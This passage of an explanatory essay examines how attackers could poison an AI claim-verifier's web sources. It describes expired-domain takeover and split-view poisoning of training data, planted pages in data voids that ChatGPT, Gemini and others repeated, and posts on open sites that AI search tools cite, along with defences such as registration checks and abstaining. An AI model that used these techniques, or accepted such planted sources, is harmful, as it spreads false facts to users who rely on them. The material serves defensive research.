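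A hoax also doesn't need a supporting website. Between about 2012 and 2022, a contributor known as Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles of invented or distorted Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, many with footnotes to Russian-language works that few readers could check. A test of domain age would not have flagged these articles.

The rule fit the hoax that inspired it, because Stoner had bought a new domain and cited no other source. An attacker who knows about the rule and doesn't want to wait for a new domain to age can buy a lapsed one that already has a history and, sometimes, a good reputation.

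## Expired domains that keep their trusted name

Customers rent domain names, often for a year at a time, through retailers called registrars. If a customer stops paying, somebody else can rent the same name, and every link and approved list that contains it then points to the new holder's website.

An expired .com name usually takes a couple of months to change hands. The registrar has up to 45 days after expiry to cancel the registration. The old holder then has 30 days to recover the name for an extra fee, and the central registry releases it 5 days later. Specialist companies run programs that re-register valuable names as soon as they become free, a practice known as dropcatching. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security company Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 expired names re-registered every day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations.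 Registrars also auction expired names before the registry releases them.

An allowlist that names a domain therefore approves whoever holds it at the time of the check. The encryption certificate behind a browser's padlock symbol doesn't solve this, because most certificates prove only that the site's operator controls the domain, which a new holder does. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains for the other half of their 2023 study and obtained valid certificates for all of them.

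### One approved address, two holders

Suppose a small charity for lorry drivers publishes a list of bridge weight limits on its own .com domain. (The charity is as imaginary as Mill Lane bridge.)

1. **March 2023:** A reviewer reads the site, sees the correct limit of 7.5 tonnes for Mill Lane bridge, and adds the domain to a verifier's allowlist.
2. **1 May 2025:** The charity has closed, nobody pays the renewal fee, and the registration expires.
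3. **About 20 July 2025:** The registry releases the name. An attacker registers it for about $12, copies the charity's old pages from a public web archive, and changes 7.5 to 18.
4. **October 2025:** The attacker proposes the 18-tonne entry. The verifier finds the page, sees that its domain is on the allowlist, and returns "supported".

Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the reviewer and the later reader see different content at the same address. The attack costs more than editing Wikipedia, but the attacker doesn't have to time it. No volunteer editor can undo the change, so the page stays false for as long as the attacker pays for the domain.

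### Counting the domains for sale

Carlini and colleagues measured this weakness in collections of images used to train AI models. Because of storage and copyright concerns, these collections often contain only web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after the collection came out.

The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten collections, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it directly, which excluded names that speculators already held. Then they calculated how many images an attacker could control with $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first.

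The answer was between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the collection. A later table in the same paper gives slightly different minimum figures, some of which appear here:

| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
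| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Older collections generally had more expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and an attacker could have bought 0.1% of it that day. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is roughly 40,000 images in the first or 75,000 in the second.

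### A year of requests to purchased domains

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if somebody still visits it. To measure such visits, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection, three that hosted many images and three chosen at random, and logged every request for a year from August 2022. The domains received about 15 million requests a month.

Most of the visitors may not have been downloading a collection, because search engines and other programs also crawl old addresses. The researchers counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the collection's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the collection. For CC-3M, these conditions reduced the count from 2,401 visiting addresses a month to 64.

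The paper reports that more than 800 downloads met the conditions over six months, and an attacker could have poisoned any of them. The researchers' sites returned an error for every image request. The home page offered to give the domain back to anyone who had let it expire by accident, but nobody contacted the researchers.

### Looking for real attacks

Anyone could have used this method for years, so the team also looked for signs of past use by searching for domains that had changed hands since a collection's release and now served different images.

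The researchers had the original images for CC-3M, and they checked every domain in it with more than ten images. When they compared how the images looked, they found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. When they compared the files exactly, they found two more. Both registrations had lapsed, but each domain still had the same owner, who had only saved the images in a different format.

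LAION-400M was harder to search because so much of it had changed. Within months of its release, about 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one altered image. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most alterations, and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence against a large, crude attack on either collection. It can't rule out a careful attack on a few images, especially in LAION-400M, where the researchers didn't examine most of the altered domains.

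### From images to text

Domains change hands the same way whether they host text or images, and approving an address once and reading it later is a mistake in both cases. The percentages describe huge collections that programs gathered with little human selection, so they don't apply to an allowlist, which might hold a few hundred sites that somebody chose partly because they seemed stable. I expect a much smaller share of those to lapse, though nobody seems to have measured it.

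Someone poisoning a model's training data can buy whichever domains are cheapest, but an attacker targeting a single claim needs a domain that is on the allowlist and could plausibly publish weight limits. Often none will be for sale. With a text reference, an attacker who does buy one can rewrite everything the verifier reads except the address, whereas in the image study the captions were fixed and only the pictures could change.

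### What buyers do with old names

Most known reuse of old domains is commercial. The journalist Kate Knibbs found that one entrepreneur in Serbia ran more than 2,000 sites on such domains, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. These domains included the former addresses of the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily* and an official Vatican website.

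Some new holders imitate the old site closely. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) describes how AI-generated articles took over the website of the *Ashland Daily Tidings*, a local Oregon newspaper, after it closed in 2023. Haas, reporting for OPB, the state's public broadcaster, traced at least two of the supposed staff members' names to writers at the *Daily Mail* in London (OPB, 2024). A verifier that had the paper on record only as an established local source would find what looked like a working newsroom.

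The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, is closer to the bridge example because its new owners also changed old material. The site shut in 2015. In 2024 it reappeared with new articles under the names of former staff, and 404 Media found that the owners had "recreated" its archive by using a program to summarise the original articles. A reviewer who approved TUAW for its original reporting would have approved text the site no longer carried. The domain apparently never lapsed, either. Tedium (2024), citing the technology site Engadget, reports that Yahoo, the previous owner, had quietly sold it.

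CambridgeAnalytica.org once belonged to the political data firm that closed in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data. It is now a content farm called *CA Privacy Watch*. In *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, Dupré (2026) found extensive plagiarism and at least one invented writer on the site. Much of its content is about data and privacy, which still roughly fits the name.

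These buyers wanted visitors and advertising money, and none seems to have planted a particular false fact to deceive a verifier. Still, a verifier that trusts the domain would accept their errors as readily as an attacker's lie. A targeted change to one sentence would also be much harder for a journalist to spot than a site full of fake authors.

### Dead and resold sources on Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles cite millions of web pages, and many of the sites behind them have disappeared. In a 2011 count cited in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), about 18% of 4.5 million references had links that no longer worked. A resold domain that now serves a casino page would have counted as working, so the share of citations that no longer led to the original source was probably higher.

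Wikipedia has used automated programs since 2015 to save copies of cited pages and replace dead links with those copies. *MegaWika 2* (2025), which describes a large collection of Wikipedia articles and their sources, reports that the programs can't copy some sites for technical reasons, and that the program that saves cited pages checks only new edits, so it can miss citations that were already there.

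Wikipedia editors call a source "usurped" when somebody else has taken over its domain, typically after it expired. Wikipedia's *Link rot/Usurpations* explains what to do if no archived copy exists. Editors keep the citation without its link if a reader could check the source offline, as with a newspaper article, and delete the citation if the source existed only on the web. They can do this only after someone notices the takeover. In November 2024 an editor reported that a gambling site had taken over empoweringindia.org, which 655 pages cited. By then an automated program had changed the titles of those citations.

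There appears to be no recent count of how many Wikipedia citations lead to resold domains. A verifier that follows footnotes can avoid many of these domains by reading the archived copy when the citation links to one.

### Google's policy on expired domains

Search engines partly protect verifiers that search the web. In March 2024, Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "expired domain abuse", and Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reported that enforcement began that month.

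Google defines expired domain abuse as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings, with content of little or no value to users. Its examples include casino content on a former elementary school's site, medical products on a former medical charity's site, and commission-earning affiliate links on a former government agency's site. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results.

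The definition fits the casino better than the false weight limit. If an attacker restores a useful list of bridges and alters one number, most of the content still has value, so Google's systems would be unlikely to flag it. Google's general description of spam now also covers attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search. That is closer to what the attacker is doing, but Google would still have to notice the attempt. The policy also has no effect on a verifier that fetches pages directly from sites on an allowlist.

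There is little evidence on whether Google's policy works. Buyers are still interested in expired domains. Infoblox estimates that one operator, which runs a network of sports-streaming sites that promotes gambling, has spent over $7 million on them for their visitors and reputation. But nobody outside Google knows how many reused sites it has demoted, so we can't tell much about the policy's effect from the sites that remain.

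The expired-domain policy also doesn't cover sites that change owners while still running. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered Content Mills*, describe how Brown Brothers Media bought publications including *Space Daily* and *Silicon Canals* and filled them with AI-generated articles. Some were plagiarised or invented, and the articles often appeared at the top of Google News. The company stopped publishing in September 2026, after the journalists exposed it. Google has separate rules against mass-produced content, but the expired-domain policy did not apply because the domains had never expired.

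### What registration records reveal

Besides the registration date, public records usually show when a domain's current term ends and which registrar handles it. They often hide the holder's name. The simplest test for an allowlist uses the registration date:

t_registered > t_approved

If the current registration began after the reviewer approved the site, the domain has lapsed in between and the approval no longer counts. The charity's domain fails this test because the reviewer approved the site in March 2023 and the current registration dates from July 2025. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which websites that load code from other domains would block any domain registered after a chosen date.

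The test takes almost no effort to run. It will raise a false alarm when an owner forgets to renew and then registers the same name again, but a reviewer can restore the approval in a few minutes. Its main weakness is that a registrar can auction an expired name before the registry deletes it, in which case the buyer takes over the existing registration and keeps its old date. TUAW would presumably have passed the test as well, since its domain was apparently sold without lapsing.

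A verifier can also watch for a new registrar, a new hosting company or new name servers (the machines that supply a site's address to browsers). Sales often change at least one of these, but so do routine moves to a cheaper host. A buyer who takes over a whole company may change none of them.

Thieves can take control of a domain without buying it. *Domijn* (2026), a study of registrars' security, found that many of their weaknesses lay in badly implemented two-factor authentication, the extra login step meant to stop someone who has only a password. An intruder in the owner's account can redirect the whole site without changing the registration date. The records for a main domain also don't show who controls each subdomain, a separate address under it. 404 Media found AI-generated spam on a subdomain of vaccines.gov, a US government site. An allowlist should therefore approve only the exact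 host that the reviewer read, not everything under the main domain.

*DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a stricter way to maintain an allowlist of trustworthy but little-visited sites. It drops a domain that has ever used an expired certificate, has recently shown the kind of placeholder page that speculators put up, or has lost more than half of its links from other sites. Checking for lost links is useful because a domain's new holder can't easily control them, but it can miss a change of ownership because many webmasters never remove old links. The certificate rule would exclude honest small organisations with careless administrators, whose sites may be the only references available for a minor bridge.

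### What the pages themselves reveal

The verifier can save a description of each site when a reviewer approves it and later check whether the site's subject has changed. This check easily catches a casino on a school's old domain. It works less well on TUAW, which still covered Apple, and not at all on the copied charity site, where only one number is different.

Flagging every change instead, for instance by comparing cryptographic hashes, would catch the altered number but also many harmless updates. Earlier research cited in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) found that more than 75% of web references in scholarly papers led to content that had changed since the author cited it.

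### Approvals that run out

Since every automatic test misses some changes of ownership, approvals should also expire on a fixed date unless a person renews them. With yearly renewal, a new owner who takes over at a random time has about six months on average before the next review. An attacker who watches for the review can restore the correct figure that week.

It is better to check a domain on its expiry date, when a lapse is most likely. For .com names, one check on that day isn't enough, because the registry automatically extends the recorded term by a year while the registrar decides whether to cancel. The record can therefore show a renewal that the owner never paid for. A second check about three months later would catch most names that were released and re-registered.

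Neither date helps detect the sale of a running site between reviews. The allowlist entry should also record which organisation the reviewer meant to approve, so that the next reviewer can compare it with the current owner. Many sites name their publisher, and news reports sometimes reveal a sale that a site doesn't mention.

When a review finds that a domain has a new owner, removing it from the trusted list protects only future verdicts. The assistant also has to recheck every stored claim that relied on the domain after the change, which it can do only if it saved the source and date of each check. If the date of the change is unknown, it has to go back to the last review that confirmed the previous owner.

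## Search results for questions that few pages answer

An attacker doesn't need to take over a trusted website if no trusted website answers the question. In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal site called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters, and he ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. By his account in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google were both repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

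Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews shown above its search results both repeated his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo also points out that Google's search statistics for the topic show a flat line. Nobody had been asking which tech reporter could eat the most hot dogs, so nobody else had written about it.

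Researchers call a topic with few or no reliable pages about it a data void. Stoner's card-game championship filled a similar void with the help of a Wikipedia edit, whereas Germain used only one page on his own site.

### What happened to the hot-dog champion

The ranking didn't last. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview answered that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, then, when asked for real information, traced Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source.

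Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had noticed the problem. They may have changed something, but the retest can't show whether they did, because by then a search for the topic also found the BBC article exposing the hoax. Germain had written a second fake page, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When Scientific American interviewed him after the BBC article, the presenter searched Google for the subject, and the AI Overview described two of the officers Germain had invented. Any fix Google had made therefore did not cover this second topic, which few other pages discussed.

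Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool she targeted still named him. Germain suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his position, even though the BBC article said the ranking was false. If he is right, a verifier that counts how many pages mention a claim could count a debunking as support.

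### Google's spam policy

Google's general description of spam used to cover only techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly", as Search Engine Land shows. On 15 May 2026, Google added AI answers to the description, which its *Latest documentation updates* calls a clarification. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google says it had already enforced these rules.

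In that case the rules were in force in February and did not stop Germain's page. Most of the practices Google lists as spam leave traces that a program can look for, such as bought links, repeated keywords or hundreds of near-identical pages. A single readable page with one false statement has none of these. Since April 2026 Google has said it may also act on users' spam reports, but somebody has to notice the false statement first. The policy does not cover ChatGPT or any other tool outside Google Search.

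India TV, reporting on a BBC follow-up, says researchers have seen chatbots add warnings to doubtful answers or leave out questionable sites, but it gives no figures.

### Planting 56 pages

Germain's test involved two topics and no fixed set of questions. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran a controlled experiment on the same weakness:

1. Two of the researchers drafted 90 short invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology.
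2. Their colleagues threw out 34 of them, for instance because a claim could do harm or because real pages already covered it. They checked this by asking ChatGPT for everything it could find.
3. ChatGPT wrote one web page for each of the remaining 56 claims. Each page included made-up names or phrases that the researchers could recognise later in an answer.
4. The researchers published the pages. After 25 days they put three differently worded questions about each claim to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which gave them 504 answers.

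Before publishing, they also asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics. It denied 17 of the claims and connected the other 6 with real concepts. These answers give the experiment a baseline that Germain's and Stoner's tests lacked.

The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 linked to the page in their text, 5 used its content without a link, and 7 only listed it among their sources.

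The choice of website made the largest difference. "Submitted" in the table means the researchers asked Google to index the page, which any site owner can do.

| Where the page was | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain more than six years old | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

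Without the bottom row, the success rate is 42.3%. The zeros are probably there because the search engines had not found those pages after 25 days, not because the tools found and rejected them. If so, they offer little protection, since submitting a page is free. The new sites were on GitHub Pages, which hosts simple websites for free, so an attacker could get into 29% of answers for almost no money. An old domain costs more. The study doesn't show which of the old domain's qualities helped, because besides its age it had links from other sites, other indexed pages and automatic indexing by Google.

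Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three tools overall and conclude that users can't protect themselves by switching. That is true on average, but Gemini rarely used pages on new sites and used most of those on the old domain, while ChatGPT used both at about the same rate. Each figure is based on only about 20 pages, and the study didn't test whether the effect of the website depends on the tool. Still, someone building a verifier on one of these tools should look at that tool's results rather than the average.

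### Five ways to find or make a void

The researchers took their methods from Golebiewski and boyd, who first described data voids in search engines. All five assume that the attacker has already persuaded people to ask about the topic, for example by mentioning it in a parents' forum. The figures compare the odds of success for each method with the average of the five. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

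| Method | Example from the study | Odds compared with average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the claim to a recent event | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red | 3.57 times | 1.55 to 8.25 |
| Coin a new term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where sensors are switched off | 1.19 times | 0.79 to 1.77 |
| Reuse an outdated term | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm | 1.10 times | 0.72 to 1.68 |
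| Rename a familiar concept | "Dual proof login" for two-factor authentication | 0.74 times | 0.50 to 1.11 |
| Prompt a conspiratorial question | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 0.29 times | 0.18 to 0.45 |

Only the first and last methods clearly differ from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that loaded questions make the tools more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation. The size of each effect is very uncertain because there are only 10 or 11 pages per method. The statistical approximation they used also tends to make intervals too narrow.

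An attacker can often frame a claim so that the lack of older pages looks normal. If the claim is that Mill Lane bridge reopened in 2019, a verifier might expect to find some old pages about it. The attacker can avoid this by claiming instead that the bridge reopened last week with an 18-tonne limit.

Some topics were much easier to exploit than others, and the researchers couldn't tell why. A page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers on that topic. A page about the return of infrared file transfer between phones appeared in none, although both pages were on the same aged domain. Differences between topics account for nearly 37% of the variation that the measured factors don't explain, so the 504 answers provide much less information than 504 independent tests would.

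### Page features, wording and tone

Search-engine optimisation (SEO) means writing, linking or placing pages so that search engines rank them higher. A newer version, generative engine optimisation, is meant to get pages into AI answers. Guerra and colleagues first looked for page features that might help with this. They used 282 difficult search questions from an existing benchmark and the pages that ChatGPT retrieved and cited for them. Pages with accurate technical terms had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics near the top had 2.11 times the odds. Fluent prose was associated with lower odds. These are correlations, and the pages also differed in other ways.

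In the main experiment, 46 planted pages had five of the promising features and 10 had none of them. The features made no detectable difference. Pages with them had an estimated 0.91 times the average odds, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.17, and a further test ruled out a doubling or halving. This is presumably because good presentation helps a page beat its competitors, and a page in a data void has no competitors.

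The planted page came up 34% of the time for questions in an excited tone, 31% for a neutral tone and 28% for a sceptical one. These differences are in the expected direction but could be due to chance, since the odds for sceptical questions were 0.77 times the average, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.06. The results rule out a twofold effect of tone but not a smaller one.

Adding terms from the planted page to a neutral question raised the rate from 31% to 39%. Verifiers often build their searches from the claim itself, so an attacker who proposes the entry also supplies the search terms and can choose ones that match the planted page.

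### Appearing in an answer and being believed

The 31% includes answers that disputed the planted page or passed on its claim with a warning. The researchers therefore checked the 149 answers that had cited or used a page and found a warning or expression of doubt in 40 of them (26.8%). The other 109 make up 22% of all 504 answers.

Among answers that cited or used a planted page, 41% carried a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Gemini warned less often than the other two tools. Of all sceptical questions, 15% led to an answer that presented the planted material without a warning, compared with 25% of neutral ones. The 15% figure is the study's closest approximation to a verifier's error rate, because a verifier should also ask for reasons to doubt the claim.

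Even that figure isn't a rate of wrong verdicts, because the study didn't ask any tool to accept or reject a claim. It also didn't offer the option of abstaining. Someone who asks what "algorithmic sanctuary zones" are gets a reasonable answer from the only page that defines them, because people who coin a term can decide what it means. The answer becomes a problem when it also presents the page's invented facts as true.

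The study also didn't compare data voids with well-covered topics. The researchers explain that a fair comparison is difficult because success already varies so much from topic to topic. They included one heavily reported story, the Epstein case, with an invented detail about an acrylic-nails company. The planted page appeared in one of nine answers. This fits the idea that other coverage protects against planted pages, but several pages on obscure topics were even less successful.

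### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of hundreds of websites that has spread pro-Kremlin news since 2014, relying heavily on machine translation. Chatbots sometimes cite it, and researchers disagree about whether this is because the network publishes so much or because it covers subjects that few others do.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 study with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. DFRLab is concerned about this volume because AI companies train their models on Wikipedia, so the material could reach the models that way as well as through search. The study also cites a report from the same month in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that popular AI tools had taken in millions of the network's records.

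Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) took the opposite view in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Guerra and colleagues summarise the paper as linking the network's appearances in chatbot answers to data voids rather than to a flood of disinformation.

DFRLab's own chatbot evidence doesn't settle the matter. In what it calls "a simple test", ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini neither warned users about the Pravda network nor refused to direct them to it. DFRLab doesn't say how many questions it asked or how often Pravda appeared. The questions also seem to have asked for the network's content fairly directly, since DFRLab contrasts them with another researcher's "non-direct" question about a statistic, which ChatGPT answered by citing a Pravda site. Fetching a site's articles on request is a different mistake from using the site to answer an ordinary question.

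Results depend as much on how researchers count as on the questions they ask. DFRLab and CheckFirst also found 153 Community Notes on X that linked to Pravda sites. Most debunked a false claim or pointed out its Russian origin, and about 70 explicitly called the content fake. Counting every link as contamination would have made these corrections look like successes for the network. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, the result drops from 31% to 22% when answers with warnings and mere listings are left out. Two audits of the same chatbot answers could easily differ by that much just because they count differently.

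If volume is the cause, Pravda sites should turn up even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well, and more often as the network publishes more. If voids are the cause, the sites should turn up mainly where little else exists. A single planted page was often enough, which gives some support to the void explanation. But Guerra and colleagues never tried publishing hundreds of pages, so their experiment can't rule out an effect of volume.

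Some of DFRLab's Wikipedia findings would also fit the second explanation. Links in the Russian edition were mostly in articles about Russian people, dated events and regional politics, and the Bashkir edition had more links (28) than the German one (19). An editor writing in Bashkir about a local official may have few other sources. This is only a possible reading, however, and DFRLab sees the pattern as an attempt to reach Russia's domestic audience.

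I think voids and publishing volume often work together, because a network that publishes on everything, in dozens of languages, will eventually have the only page on some subject. If voids explain most of the network's appearances in search results, a verifier can avoid most of the damage by abstaining on questions that few pages answer. It also has to guard against the network on well-covered subjects if volume matters by itself.

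### Recognising thin coverage

Search engines usually return results even when few pages answer the question. A search for the Mill Lane weight limit may produce dozens of pages about other bridges, other Mill Lanes and lorry regulations in general, and only one that gives a limit for this bridge. The verifier should therefore count only the pages that address the specific point, and count several pages from one site as one. If the total is one, coverage is thin, however many links the search returned.

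Dates can also help the verifier spot planted pages. If a bridge reopened in 2019 and every page that mentions its new limit appeared last month, somebody may have written those pages to mislead the verifier. An attacker can put a false date on a page, so the verifier should use the date when a web archive or search engine first recorded the page. This check doesn't work for breaking news, where every page is new. In that case, the verifier can wait a few days and search again, since local reporters or the council may have written something by then.

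The verifier should also search using words the proposer didn't choose. "Mill Lane bridge weight limit" is a better query than "Mill Lane bridge reopened 18 tonnes" because it doesn't favour pages that contain the false figure. When a concept has been renamed, it helps to replace the unfamiliar term with the established one. A search for "two-factor authentication" finds thousands of reliable pages that a search for "dual proof login" might miss.

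Attackers can adapt if they know the exact queries. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website sent its internal search queries to the user's browser, along with the addresses it had retrieved. After they reported this, OpenAI removed some of the internal data but intentionally left the queries and addresses available, because the website uses them for its display. Showing this information lets honest users check an answer, but a verifier that accepts entries from strangers may be safer if it shows the queries only to the people who run it.

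### When nothing contradicts the claim

A verifier that finds one supporting page and no objections may take the lack of objections as a good sign. How much it should count depends on whether the search would have found an objection if the claim were false. Call the chance of that c, and assume for simplicity that the search never finds an objection to a true claim. Then, when the search finds none:

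odds that the claim is true, after the search = odds before the search × 1 / (1 − c)

If the odds beforehand are even, the effect of a search that finds no objections depends on c. For a famous bridge whose weight limit appears on many official and news pages, c might be 0.95. The search then multiplies the odds by 20, which makes the claim about 95% likely. For Mill Lane bridge, c might be 0.05, so the search multiplies the odds by only 1.05 and raises the claim's probability from 50% to about 51%. In a data void, finding no objections is practically no evidence for the claim, and the verifier should treat it as no support.

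A supporting page is good evidence for a claim only when the page probably wouldn't exist if the claim were false. A verifier can't assume this if the person proposing the entry could have written the page in 20 minutes.

A verifier can estimate c roughly by testing its own searches. For example, it could take ten nearby bridges of similar size whose limits it already knows, search for each with a deliberately wrong figure, and count how often the results contradict that figure. If they do so for nine of the ten, the council evidently publishes its limits, and finding no contradiction for Mill Lane is some evidence that the claim is true. If they do so for only one, finding no contradiction would be expected even if the claim were false. Ten bridges give only a crude estimate, and it applies only to claims of the same kind.

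### Abstaining by rule

Telling the language model to be sceptical doesn't seem to be enough to make it notice thin evidence. In the experiment, even sceptical questions produced a warning in fewer than half of the answers that cited or used a planted page. The answers also changed from day to day, with 14% to 18% of topics changing status for a given tool between the last two daily runs, for instance from cited to absent. A fixed rule outside the model is less simple but more dependable. For example, the verifier could return "not verified" whenever only one site addresses the point and c is low, even if the model rates that site as convincing.

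Such a rule also rejects true claims. Guerra and colleagues warn that a defence against data voids can easily dismiss legitimate material from niche or minority sources, and think that telling the two apart may take human judgement. Most facts about small bridges, village festivals and minor illnesses appear on few pages for innocent reasons. Losing some true entries may be acceptable for bridge weight limits, because a lorry on a weak bridge can kill someone. It probably isn't acceptable for museum opening hours, which the assistant could store with a note that they come from a single website.

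"Not verified" should also come with a reason. If the references conflict, somebody has to decide between them. If there are hardly any references, more searching won't help much, and the quickest way to settle the Mill Lane limit is to ask the council or look at the sign on the bridge.

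## Trusted websites where anyone can post

The council that looks after Mill Lane bridge probably has a website, and most reviewers would add it to an allowlist without much thought. Suppose the site has a forum where residents report potholes. An attacker opens an account and writes, "Mill Lane bridge takes 18 tonnes now, I checked with highways last week." The post is on the council's domain, so a verifier that approves whole domains trusts it as much as an official notice.

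Text that ordinary account holders publish on a site is called user-generated content. Reddit consists almost entirely of it, but many sites known for their own material carry some too. Newspapers print readers' comments under articles, universities let students share files, and software companies run help forums. A reader can tell from a domain name who runs a site but can't tell who wrote a given page. Comments are the hardest to separate from a site's own material because they share an address with the article, and a program that extracts the page's text may combine the two.

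Posting is also cheaper than buying a lapsed domain. Search engines already visit the site, and its reputation comes free.

### How much AI search relies on open sites

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI search tools 120 questions in March 2026. Four of the tools, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, serve mainly English speakers, and six are Chinese. The tools' answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

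A few domains received a large share of the citations. The 20 domains that DeepSeek cited most accounted for 20.5% of its citations, the lowest share among the ten tools. For Baidu's assistant Wenxin, the share was 70.8%, and nearly a quarter of its citations went to sites that Baidu owns. The tools had few of their most-cited domains in common, so an attacker has to study the tool that a verifier uses.

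Between six and ten of each tool's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. The cited pages may still come from professionals, since YouTube, for example, hosts broadcasters as well as hobbyists.

To find out how hard posting is, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 such sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 15 sites, the barriers to both steps were low or medium. Eighteen sites published posts within minutes or with no visible delay. The requirements varied a good deal:

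| Site | To open an account | To post | Risk of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email address | No limit found | Low |
| Medium | Email address | 2 posts a day | Low |
| Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site | Phone number | 3 to 5 posts a day | Higher for new accounts |
| Sohu, a Chinese news portal | Real-name identification | 5 posts a day | Low |
| Reddit | Email address | Enough "karma", points from other users' votes | High |
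| Toutiao, a Chinese news platform | Phone number | At least 1,000 followers and a minimum readership | Not tested |

### Planting articles where the tools look

Liu and colleagues then tested whether new posts on these sites would reach the tools' answers. They wrote articles on three topics: an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing debate about technology. They posted one article per topic on each of nine sites that the tools often cited, and gave each article distinctive phrases or figures that they could recognise later. They then asked every tool about the topics daily for a week and collected 1,004 answers.

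Eight of the ten tools cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. The other topics did much worse:

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later answers citing an article | Later answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

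"Later answers" are those a tool gave from the day it first cited an article on the topic. The percentages look high because they exclude tools that never cited one. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Of the 176 answers that cited a planted article, 129 were about the invented concept.

The concept filled a data void because no other pages covered it, while the opinion competed with years of existing discussion. The product was also new, but a tool can answer a shopping question with real products. These explanations fit the results but are not proven, because the topics also differed in the kind of question asked. A claim about the limit on Mill Lane bridge would resemble the concept if no other page gave the limit, and the opinion if many did.

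Another test used ten more invented topics, from foods to television programmes, with only three posts on each. For nine of the topics, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a detail from one. Of all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a detail. This test is a better guide than the first to what happens when an attacker can choose an obscure subject.

Posting more articles led to more citations, but with diminishing returns. One article on Sohu led to 24 citations across the ten tools, and 20 articles led to 128. The test for each number of articles used a different invented topic, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

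Deleting a post doesn't immediately remove its content from AI answers. The researchers took down their articles on the three original topics on the eleventh day, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao was still citing the invented concept on the fifteenth, when they stopped checking. A council that removes a false forum post within an hour may still see its content in an AI answer days later.

### The self-hosted site that nobody cited

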